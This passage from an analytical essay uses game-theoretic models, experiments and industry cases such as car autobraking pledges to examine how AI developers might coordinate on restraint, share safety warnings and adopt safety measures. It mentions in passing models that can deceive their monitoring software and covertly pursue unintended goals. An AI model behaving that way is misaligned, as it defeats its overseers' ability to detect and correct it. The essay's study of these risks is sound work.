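I think the assumption that rivals can respond fits better for companies that release models every few months, because they can see one another's releases and delays and have many chances to adjust their pace. Tan's assumption fits better just before a release that would decide the whole contest, when a player that waited would have no later chance to respond. It also fits a rival whose pace no one can observe. The two results may therefore apply to different stages of the same race, which would be a reason to establish restraint early.

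### What both papers leave out

The main results of both papers concern two firms. With more rivals, restraint may require several of them to respond, because the danger remains if even one is unwilling to stop. If a developer has four rivals and each has an independent 80% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is 41%.

One developer stopping could also encourage the others to continue. Suppose each active developer adds 0.3 to the hazard rate and gains 0.5 from its own progress. Two active developers face a hazard of 0.6, which exceeds that gain, but if one stops, the other faces only 0.3 and prefers to continue. This can't happen in the main version of *Racing to Ruin*, because the hazard depends only on the most advanced technology. Fudenberg and Koh expect that coordination would be harder if the hazard also depended on the number of active firms. Bueno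 de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation or the entry of a cautious public developer improves welfare in some circumstances.

Both papers treat a disaster only as a loss of profit. The people who run and staff AI companies could also lose their own lives, and many of them care about the lives of others. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted losses to society.

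Suppose a firm in the earlier example with a doubling hazard regards a disaster as twice as bad as losing its future profits. It would then stop when the hazard rate reached 0.25 instead of 0.5. If both firms held this view and could immediately see when the other stopped, the chance of disaster before they stopped would fall from 48% to 25%. Staff who care about safety might also tell outsiders when their employer breaks a promise to slow down, which would speed up detection.

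In *Racing to Ruin*, no firm can fake a stop. A real developer could announce a pause and continue in secret, or move its researchers to a project that poses the same danger. Rivals would therefore have reason to doubt even a sincere announcement, and the time they needed to check it would add to the detection delay.

In both papers, the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose instead that each would gain 0.5 from further progress, but one believes the hazard rate is 1 and the other believes it is 0.3. The less worried firm would continue even after seeing its rival stop. To its rival, it would look just like the type that never stops, although it is acting sensibly given its beliefs. Convincing evidence of the danger might make it stop, but faster detection would not.

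## Why private warnings may not move a rival

A developer that finds evidence of danger usually wants its rivals to act on it too. For example, if its newest model can deceive the software that monitors it, rivals with similar models probably have the same problem. But rivals that receive a private warning may suspect the developer of exaggerating, because they know it would gain if they slowed down. They may also take the warning as a sign that the developer is further ahead than they thought.

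*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) describes how beliefs about a rival's capability can raise or lower the danger. An actor that overestimates its rival's capability may put too much into capability and too little into safety. An actor that learns it is far behind may give up the race.

### Warnings that rivals doubt

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, models two competing laboratories. Each laboratory has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

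The paper finds a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that something stays in its old state well past the point where conditions favour a new one. In the model, laboratories fear losing their position in the race, so they act only once the risk is too high. As a result, even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together.

Suppose each of two rival developers can spend 10 on a project that removes a danger that would cost it 100 if it occurred. If nothing else mattered, a developer would start the project once it thought the danger was more than 10% likely. But the project also delays its next model, and a developer that does the project alone loses customers worth 30 to its rival. The project therefore costs a developer 40 whatever the rival does, 10 for the work and 30 in customers it either loses or fails to win, so the threshold rises to 40%. A warning that raises both developers'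 estimates from 5% to 25% would not lead either to start, although each would be 15 better off if both did the project.

The paper's other main result is that a laboratory can undermine trust in shared evidence by selectively disclosing results to make a warning look more severe. Suppose a test always flags a dangerous model and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time, and the rival initially thinks the danger is 10% likely. If the laboratory runs one test and it flags the model, the rival's estimate should rise to 53%, which is enough to make it act in the example above. If the rival suspects that the laboratory ran ten independent tests and reported only a flag, its estimate should rise to just 15%, because ten tests would flag a safe model at least once 65% of the time.

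According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. A developer gains little from an exaggeration that its rival will soon expose. But the leading developer will often see a danger first, before its rivals have a model on which to reproduce it. Rivals therefore find a warning hardest to believe when it would give them the most time to prepare.

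The paper also assesses how well current early warning systems resist strategic manipulation. It offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case about AI scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If developers agreed on a scoring procedure before they had results, a sender would probably find it harder to present only the alarming ones.

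A rival may believe a warning and still not slow down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that even a "warning shot", a limited disaster that everybody can see, would do little to slow the race unless it changed the players' payoffs. In Tan's model, the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not deter a player that is sure its rival will release anyway, and it can hurry a player that thinks its own system is safer. Tan expects a warning shot to help only if it is severe enough to lead to liability rules or agreements to share very large profits.

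### Warnings that reveal progress

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) assumes that a warning contains proof of the danger, which rules out exaggeration. The rival may still respond by speeding up.

Ding's motivating case is from April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A week later, OpenAI expanded its own programme giving security specialists access to its models, but Ding notes that public records can't show whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that news of progress can redirect a rival's research. In a case that involved no safety warning, OpenAI reported that it began targeted work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the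 equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In the model, laboratory A may have proof that its system has a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its project is advanced, meaning it has reached a milestone but laboratory B could still catch up. If A publishes a warning, outside defenders take a protective measure, such as patching software. B then either keeps its planned pace or accelerates.

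A warning gives B a reason to be careful, because rushing is riskier when the danger is real. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a warning also suggests that A is ahead. Let *V* be what B gains by accelerating if A is advanced and *v* what it gains if A is not. Accelerating costs B *c*, plus *h* if the danger is confirmed. After a warning, B accelerates only if it thinks the probability that A is advanced is at least

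*u* = (*c* + *h* − *v*)/(*V* − *v*)

Let *q* be the share of advanced projects among those with proof of danger. In equilibrium, warnings sometimes make B accelerate if *q* is greater than *u*, but never if it isn't. In Ding's numerical example, *V* is 10, *v* is 0, and *c* and *h* are both 3, so *u* is 0.6. Since *q* is 0.7, B sometimes accelerates. If the confirmed danger added 5 to B's costs instead of 3, *u* would be 0.8 and B would keep to its planned pace. So in this model, a sufficiently serious danger deters B from accelerating.

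B accelerates after only some warnings, because advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up and are therefore more likely to keep quiet. In the example, B's acceleration reduces A's payoff by 3 if A is advanced and by 1 if it is not. Suppose A gains 4 from warning, before subtracting the effort of preparing the report, which varies from case to case. If B always accelerated, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that only 44% of warnings would come from them, too few to make accelerating worthwhile. If B never accelerated, the share would be 70%, and B would want to accelerate. In equilibrium, B accelerates after 61% of warnings, and exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves B indifferent between accelerating and not.

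### When warnings still reduce the risk

In Ding's model, an accident harms both laboratories. In the example, the measures that defenders take after a warning lower the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, but it rises by 4 points if B accelerates. Warnings therefore reduce the risk on average as long as B accelerates after fewer than 75% of them.

Ding proves that if a lower risk of the shared accident is laboratory A's only reward for warning laboratory B, any warning A chooses to send also makes B safer. A has to pay for the report and may lose part of its lead, so it would send the warning only if doing so made an accident less likely even after allowing for B's response. Since both laboratories face the same accident, B's risk would fall too.

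The guarantee can fail if A gains something else from warning, such as publicity, a subsidy or lighter regulation. The table shows the effect of such a reward in Ding's example. The last column gives the change in the overall probability of an accident, compared with a world where nobody can warn. The changes are small because most projects have no proof of danger and most laboratories that have it stay silent.

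| Outside reward for warning | Laboratories with proof that warn | Warnings after which B accelerates | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 13% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 26% | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |

A small reward helps here because A doesn't count B's losses and would otherwise warn too rarely, but a large one does harm because B accelerates more often. In each of the first four rows, 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, so a regulator that checked only the published warnings would not notice the change in B's behaviour.

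The guarantee also requires the accident to be shared. If a warning mainly protects A's own users while B's acceleration endangers outsiders, A may warn even though this raises the total risk. When A's gain from warning is small, as in the first row, there is another equilibrium in which nobody warns, because B would take any warning as proof that A was advanced. Ding considers this equilibrium unstable, since less advanced laboratories have more to gain from warning when nobody else does.

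### Reporting in confidence

Suppose A can also report to defenders through a confidential channel that B can't observe. In Ding's example, this channel reaches fewer defenders than a public warning and lowers the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3. Either kind of report earns A an outside reward of 3.25. A therefore gains 0.25 less by reporting confidentially than by warning publicly.

With the option to report in confidence, B accelerates after 8% of public warnings, down from 61%. An advanced laboratory loses 3 if B accelerates, so it would report in confidence if the chance of that were above 0.25/3, or about 8%. If all advanced laboratories did so, B would learn nothing worrying from a public warning and would stop accelerating. In equilibrium, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the confidential channel, and both types of laboratory report more often. Accident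 risk falls by 0.159 points, compared with 0.024 without the option.

These results depend on the channel not leaking and on defenders being able to reduce the danger without B's help. If B alone could remove the danger, by changing how it trains its models, keeping the warning from B would defeat the warning's purpose.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, and that the NSA and two other agencies did not consider these discoveries an immediate and widespread threat.

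Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They kept their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries secret. They also brought forward their own move to the new standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

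Reporting to the government first resembles Ding's confidential channel, and keeping the dates secret hides some information about the companies' progress. But attackers could use the methods, which also gave the companies a reason for secrecy that is absent from Ding's model. Anthropic had been more open in July, when no system in use was at risk. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher, which its researchers found with Mythos Preview. That post revealed what the model could do, so fear of misuse probably explains the secrecy in December better than fear of pursuit. However, Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview by July, so it had less progress left to hide.

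The two companies were also about as close to verifying each other's evidence as rivals are likely to get. According to the ICML paper, this is when a warning should be most credible. They agreed on how urgent the danger was and on what to do, but each had its own evidence, so their agreement doesn't show that either persuaded the other.

Companies that had not announced any such discovery are a better test. On 2 December, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting a faster move (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had received a briefing and could not yet share all the details (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A rival that cannot check a warning may therefore still accept it if a government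 vouches for it.

People who had not been briefed had little information. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understood that those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some people online feared banks were only days or weeks from being vulnerable. The early-warning model concerns rivals who suspect that a danger is overstated, but in this case many outsiders imagined something worse than the companies described.

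The biggest difference from both models is that the protective step put companies at little competitive disadvantage. Changing encryption takes money and engineers' time, but it need not delay the next AI model, and it protects a company's own data whatever its rivals do. In the earlier example, this is like reducing the loss of customers from 30 to zero, which lowers the threshold for acting from 40% to 10%. The quick agreement is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would respond to a warning that called for restraint.

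The companies did not call for restraint in this research. They argued that laboratories outside the United States were also doing it, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But they tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The statement could still lead other developers to accelerate, because they now know that AI can help find such weaknesses. It is too early to tell. Ding points out that an observer would have to compare rivals' actions with their existing plans, and separate faster capability research from purely defensive work.

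Defenders could also act on this warning without knowing the weaknesses, because replacement standards already existed. If a developer discovered that a common training method produced deceptive models, it would have no such replacement to recommend. Its rivals would probably need to see how it trained and tested its models before they could fix their own, and those details could also help them catch up.

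## When pressure makes many developers adopt at once

Every developer may believe a warning and still wait, because some safety measures are hardly worth adopting until others have adopted them. A shared format for reporting incidents, for example, becomes more useful with each developer that uses it. With measures like this, a little pressure can lead the whole industry to adopt or have no effect.

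Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with ice hockey players. In 1969 a blow from a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green, a Boston player. One player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, that he went without because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Another, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing one, but Schelling notes that anyone watching Boston's games on television could see that he didn't.

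### Five developers and two levels of pressure

Suppose five developers can adopt the same safety measure, at costs of 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Compared with holding out, each adopter gains 2 for every other developer that has adopted, plus a fixed amount that represents pressure from customers, staff and governments. A developer adopts if its gain at least covers its cost. The table shows what each would gain if every developer with a lower cost had already adopted.

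| Developer | Cost | Gain at pressure 2 | Gain at pressure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 11 |

At pressure 2, A would gain 2 from adopting at a cost of 3, so it doesn't adopt, and neither does anyone else. But if all five had already adopted, each would gain 10, which covers even E's cost, so none would stop. At pressure 3, A adopts even if no one else has. That makes adoption worthwhile for B, and the others follow in turn.

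Once all five have adopted, the pressure can fall back to 2 without any of them leaving. If it falls below 2, E leaves, and the others then leave in reverse order.

Raising the pressure by 1 would break the deadlock at pressure 2. So would a payment of 1 to A, which could stop as soon as B had joined. No extra pressure is needed if the developers coordinate, so that each is confident the other four will adopt on the same day. Below pressure 2, coordination is not enough, because adoption would not last even if all five developers adopted.

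A cascade can also stop halfway. If C's cost were 8 instead of 6, A and B would still adopt at pressure 3, but C and D would not, because each would gain 7 at a cost of 8. That one change would leave the industry with two adopters instead of five. Stalled adoption therefore doesn't show that most developers are far from willing to adopt.

At pressure 2, A might also lead because it foresees that the others will follow. Farrell and Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that firms with identical preferences and complete information don't get stuck with an inferior standard, though they can if they are unsure of one another's preferences. In the example, A loses 1 if it leads and nobody follows, and gains 7 if everybody does, so it should lead if it thinks the chance of a full cascade is above one in eight. That threshold is low. Firms are more likely to get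 stuck this way when the first step is expensive or hard to undo.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, argued that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the costs when an industry changes standards gradually. But they found a danger of "excess momentum", because a new standard strands the users of the old one. Developers might likewise rush to adopt a common safety test because rivals are adopting it, even if a better test is available.

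### When there are too few developers to tip

In the five-developer example, holdouts gain nothing when others adopt, but many safety measures also protect developers that don't adopt them. Suppose each of eight developers gains 2 for every other adopter, whether or not it adopts. A developer that adopts loses 4 but gains an extra 1 for every other adopter.

If three developers adopt, each gets 2, compared with 0 if nobody adopts. But any of the three could get 4 by leaving, so they need a binding agreement. Once five have adopted, a sixth gets 11 by joining and 10 by staying out, so the rest join without an agreement. Schelling distinguishes the smallest group that benefits from adopting even if nobody else does, here three, from the larger group, here five, whose adoption leads everyone else to join.

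With only four developers, the same payoffs produce a prisoner's dilemma. If all four adopt, each gets 5, but any one of them could get 6 by dropping the measure. Schelling describes the prisoner's dilemma as a truncated version of the larger game, with too few people to reach the point where adopting becomes the better choice. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so a measure that would sustain itself in a larger industry may need enforcement among them. This depends on whether the benefits grow with the number of adopters or with their share of the industry. If customers come to expect a safeguard once most of the market has it, four developers may be enough.

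### Which developer to persuade

Airline security shows another reason why one company's precautions can make precautions more worthwhile for the next. Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, model airlines that can screen the bags they load themselves but not those that passengers transfer from other airlines. They cite the bomb on Pan Am flight 103, which arrived on a connecting flight.

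Suppose a bomb would cost an airline 1,000. If the airline doesn't screen the bags it checks in, there is a 10% chance that one of them destroys its plane. If the other airline doesn't screen either, there is a separate 20% chance that a bag transferred from that airline does. The first airline's screening is then worth 10% × 80% × 1,000 = 80, because in a fifth of cases the plane is lost anyway. If the other airline screens, the first airline's screening is worth 100. If screening costs 90, each airline screens only if the other does.

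This resembles the "nothing left to lose" effect in *Racing to Ruin*, but is small unless the other airline is very dangerous. If the other airline's risk were 1% instead of 20%, the airline's own screening would lose only 1% of its value.

Heal and Kunreuther define a tipping set as a group whose adoption makes it best for everyone else to adopt too. When each member affects all the others equally, the smallest tipping set consists of the players whose adoption raises the others' gains the most. For airlines, these are the ones that pass the most danger on to others. *Interdependent Security* also shows that the smallest tipping set is the cheapest one.

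Differences in cost matter too. Suppose pressure on the five developers is only 1, and a government can oblige one of them to adopt. If it chooses A, nobody follows, because B would gain 3 at a cost of 4. If it chooses E, then A gains 3 and adopts, followed by B, C and D. E is the only developer that would never adopt voluntarily at this pressure, because it would gain only 9 even if the other four had adopted. E has a net loss of 1, but the others have net gains of between 1 and 6, so they could compensate it. Obliging the most reluctant developer to adopt may therefore achieve more than a pledge from the most safety-minded one.

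### Why public news counts for more

So far, we have assumed that everyone knows the pressure and the costs. Economists use global games to study what happens when each player sees the situation slightly differently. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) begins with a two-player example by Carlsson and van Damme. In terms of adoption, a player that adopts gets θ if the other also adopts and θ − 1 if it adopts alone. A player that holds out gets 0. When θ is between 0 and 1 and both players know its value, they may both adopt or both hold out.

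Now suppose each player sees θ with its own small random error and adopts if the value it sees is above some cutoff *k*. A player that sees exactly *k* thinks the other is equally likely to have seen a higher or lower value. Its expected payoff from adopting is therefore *k* − ½, and it is indifferent only if *k* is ½. However small the errors are, the only equilibrium is for players to adopt when they see a value above ½ and hold out when they see one below it.

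With more players, a player at the cutoff should act as if every possible number of other adopters were equally likely. Suppose each of the five developers had a cost of 8. At the cutoff, each would expect two others to adopt on average, which is worth 4 to it, so it would adopt once the pressure reached 4. At pressure 3, none would adopt, even though each would gain 3 if all five did.

A public signal, which everyone sees, changes this calculation because a player learns from it about both θ and what the other player has learned. Morris and Shin measure the extra influence this gives the public signal with a "publicity multiplier". If the public signal is at ½, and it and each private signal are equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about 0.65, their formula gives a multiplier of 3. If the public signal then drops by 0.1, a player's private signal must be 0.3 higher for the player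 to be as willing to adopt as before, whereas 0.1 would be enough if the player didn't care what the other did.

Bad public news can discourage even players with more favorable private information. Each may have private information so accurate that it ignores the public signal when judging θ, yet still expect the other player to have seen a slightly worse private signal. A public signal of one third can then raise the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7.

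Advertising provides some indirect evidence. Morris and Shin report a study by Chwe (1998) of advertisements during the Super Bowl, the American football final, where the price per viewer is unusually high. The advertisers that pay extra for large audiences tend to sell products that people want partly because others have them, such as Macintosh computers and beer. These advertisers have more reason than sellers of batteries to care whether viewers know that everyone else is watching.

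### Incidents, open letters and deadlines

By this reasoning, a public accident should make developers more likely to adopt safety measures than the same evidence given to each of them privately. Each developer learns about the danger and knows that its rivals, customers and legislators have seen the same evidence.

The effect may not last, as Awrey's helmet suggests. Suppose an accident raises the pressure on the five developers from 2 to 3 for a few weeks. The pressure has to stay at 3 only until B has adopted, because a pressure of 2 is then enough to bring in the rest. But if A needs a year to build the measure, public attention will probably have moved on before anyone adopts. An accident is therefore more likely to spread a measure that is ready to use than one that developers still have to invent.

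An open letter from AI researchers can matter even if it contains nothing new about the danger, because every company's management knows that the others have read it and can count the signatures. A confidential staff survey with the same result would inform only one company. If few people sign the letter, that is public too, and developers may conclude that adoption is less likely than they thought. Signing is also much easier than adopting, so even a long list of names is limited evidence of what the signatories' employers will do.

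A common deadline also helps, by letting developers adopt at the same time so that none has to go first. In the five-developer example, this is enough at pressure 2 if each developer expects the others to meet the deadline. But a missed deadline is visible to everyone and makes the next one less believable.

### The threat of a law

Customers can keep pressing developers to adopt safety measures however many already have, but pressure from a threatened law may disappear once enough developers adopt them, which changes the incentives.

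*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) studies companies that restrain themselves to forestall regulation. Organising support for a law is costly, so companies can avoid one by giving its supporters enough of what they want. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to its supporters and getting it passed would cost them 4. If the companies voluntarily provide a little more than 6, the law is no longer worth the cost of passing it. A law that is harder to pass is a weaker threat, so if getting it passed would cost 8, the companies need to provide only a little more than 2. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where membership of conservation groups had grown, which they took as a sign of a greater threat.

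Each company would prefer that the others act to forestall regulation. Dawson and Segerson (2008), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faces an emissions tax if it doesn't meet a target voluntarily. In the model, some firms free-ride, but others still have a reason to join an agreement. The industry as a whole prefers the agreement to the tax, although the agreement doesn't meet the target at the lowest cost.

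Suppose, for example, that five developers can avoid a law by doing 15 units of safety work in total. Those that join an agreement to do the work share it equally. Doing *x* units costs a developer *x*², because each unit is harder than the one before. The table shows how many developers have a reason to stay in the agreement.

| Cost of the law to each developer | Developers in the agreement | Cost to each member | Total cost |
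|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 56 | 113 |
| 30 | 3 | 25 | 75 |
| 20 | 4 | 14 | 56 |
| 12 | 5 | 9 | 45 |

If the law would cost each developer 30, three of the five do 5 units of work each. If one of the three left, meeting the target would cost the other two 56 each. They would rather accept the law, so the one that left would face it too. A fourth developer has no reason to join, because the three meet the target without it. The total cost is 75, compared with 45 if all five shared the work and 150 under the law.

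In this example, a harsher threat leads fewer developers to take part, because a developer that stays out knows the rest will do the work anyway. Threatening each holdout instead of the whole industry would remove this free ride. The agreement may also never start, since no developer would do all 15 units alone and each would rather stay out while others join.

Members can also cheat, and McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, pointed out that earlier theory had not dealt rigorously with enforcing voluntary agreements. If checking compliance cost each member 6 in the example, three members would pay 31 each and would prefer the law at 30, so the agreement would need four members, at about 20 each.

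Xepapadeas (2004) quotes Canadian compliance ratings. Industries that relied on voluntary compliance or self-monitoring had a rating of 60%, while those under federal regulation with regular inspections averaged 94%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so inspection may not explain the whole gap.

Companies outside an agreement can also benefit by learning from it. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) notes that some agreements mainly spread cheaper ways of reducing emissions.

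### Waiting for the text of the law

The prospect of a law can also make developers wait, because waiting has more option value while nobody knows what the law will require. If a law will come whatever a developer does, the developer no longer has a reason to act early to prevent it.

Suppose there is a 60% chance of a law, and adopting a measure costs 10 now or 18 in a hurry after the law has passed. Waiting therefore costs 10.8 on average. Adopting now costs 10, plus another 18 if the law demands something different. Adopting now is cheaper on average only if the developer is at least 93% sure that a law would accept its measure.

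A threatened law should therefore encourage early adoption most while companies can still block the law or influence its content. Once the law is likely to pass but its requirements are unsettled, waiting becomes more attractive, as it did for power plants in the states that went to court over the Clean Air Interstate Rule. When the text is final, a developer can prepare without fear of having to redo the work.

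Voluntary adoption and law can also drive each other. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that legislation sometimes triggers a change in social norms, but itself results from changing attitudes and growing social pressure.

### Tipping in the laboratory

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a determined minority can overturn an established habit. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired group members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both partners typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't.

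Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates who always used a different name then joined. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other members switched. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

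This is good evidence for a sharp threshold, but Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as universal. In their model, the threshold is lower if people remember fewer past rounds and slightly higher if they are attached to the old habit. Other research suggests thresholds from 10% to 40%, and as low as 0.3% for changes in English and Spanish usage, according to *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs*.

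*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) used no confederates, so change had to come from participants, who needed their own reason to go first. In each round, the 1,020 participants, divided into 54 groups, met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more from blue, but over time each person's preference switched to green. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger for whoever had chosen the less popular colour, so the first to switch lost the most.

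Let *b* be the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and *p* the maximum penalty. A person who doesn't expect to influence anyone should switch once the share of others choosing green reaches

½ − ½ × *b*/*p*

This threshold is 43% if the benefit is 14% of the penalty, and 30% if the benefit is 40% of the penalty. The model also includes people who switch earlier because they hope to speed up the change. It predicts that enough of them will do so to tip a society if the threshold is below about 35%.

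| Condition | Threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest adopters | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| 10 people instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
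| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted 23 of the 24 results in the first four rows. The conditions in those rows changed the payoffs, much as more pressure would in the five-developer example. The poll worked almost as well without changing the payoffs. Participants in every condition already knew how fast preferences were changing, so they learned little from the poll about what people wanted. It probably worked because everybody saw the result at the same time, as the theory of global games would suggest.

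Rewarding the earliest adopters was less effective. It produced a group of first movers in every society but did not reward the slightly less willing people who had to follow them. Even in societies that changed, most first movers would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

Faster feedback reduced the number of attempts to start a change, because first movers quickly saw that most people were still choosing blue. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, faster detection makes it less risky to stop first. Faster detection may therefore help a developer that goes first only if its rivals are nearly ready to follow.

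When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high and raised it over time, particularly after losing money by mismatching. A group can thus maintain a rule that punishes changes that would benefit its own members. With six societies in each condition, the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. A gap as large as three societies against none would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

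### From groups of people to a handful of firms

The percentages don't apply to AI developers. With five companies, one adopter is 20% of the group and two are 40%, so shares in between can't be tested. The companies also differ in size, and one that supplies a third of the market may influence the others more than several small ones together.

Firms have some advantages over the participants in these experiments, who were anonymous and couldn't negotiate. A few companies can talk to each other in public, publish their conditions for adopting and see which rival is holding out. The poll suggests that even a little communication can help a lot when people want the same outcome.

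The comparison is weakest in assuming that developers, like the participants in the experiments, want the same outcome. In both experiments, mismatched partners received a penalty, so nobody gained by being the only one to keep the old habit. But a developer that keeps releasing models while its rivals stop for more testing may gain their customers. The experiments are therefore better evidence about common reporting formats or shared tests, where developers benefit from matching, than about delaying releases.

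Stakes and timing differ too. Participants in the study by Andreoni and colleagues earned about $36 on average and could change colour every round. A developer may decide on a costly measure only once or twice a year, and may be unable to reverse the decision. Small groups may also take longer to change. The ten-person societies had the lowest average earnings of any condition because their transitions took so long, and most frontier developers have fewer than ten rivals.

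## How safety measures spread in four other industries

Carmakers, chemical companies, nuclear power operators and makers of synthetic DNA have each tried to spread a safety measure through their industry before any law required it. Unlike participants in tipping experiments, they had to consider shareholders and customers, and their decisions took years.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not react in time. In September 2015, the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) challenged carmakers to make the system standard. Six months later, IIHS (2016) announced that 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market had pledged to fit it to virtually all their lighter vehicles by September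 2022. The deadline for vehicles above 8,500 pounds was three years later.

The standard was modest and easy to check. The brakes passed if they slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two track tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. Carmakers reported each year the share of their vehicles with brakes that passed, and IIHS published each company's figures. The table shows some of these figures, for production years ending in August. Carmakers that had met the 95% target no longer had to send exact figures.

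| Carmaker | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Toyota | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Ford | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| General Motors | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Porsche | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
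| Carmakers that had met the target, of 20 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |

Tesla and Mercedes-Benz met the target first, followed by Volvo and Audi. Toyota had reached 90% by 2018, so early adoption was not limited to expensive brands. Car buyers get much of the benefit of brakes that prevent crashes, so a carmaker probably lost little by going first. Some of these companies might have done the same without a pledge.

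The slowest carmakers are better evidence that the pledge mattered. In IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019), the consumer group Consumer Reports named four companies that were "letting their customers down" and warned that continued delay would show the need for a law. A year later, half of the carmakers had fulfilled the pledge, but five had equipped fewer than half of their vehicles. The pledge set no interim milestones, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020).

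The slowest automakers then caught up quickly. Stellantis more than doubled its share of vehicles with automatic braking in one year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche were all between 70% and 75% in 2022, and all four reached between 96% and 99% in 2023, the last year the pledge allowed. The common deadline seems to have caused this, helped by the published figures and the prospect of regulation. Rising customer expectations could explain a gradual increase, but they don't explain well why four companies reached the target together in the final year.

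Carmakers also met the target while leaving some vehicles without automatic brakes. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that General Motors passed 95% even with its heavier vehicles included, although only 6% of those heavier vehicles had the brakes. Jaguar Land Rover's zeros, by contrast, understate its use of automatic braking. Consumer Reports counted some form of it as standard on all the company's 2021 models, but the company had not reported that the systems met the pledge's standard.

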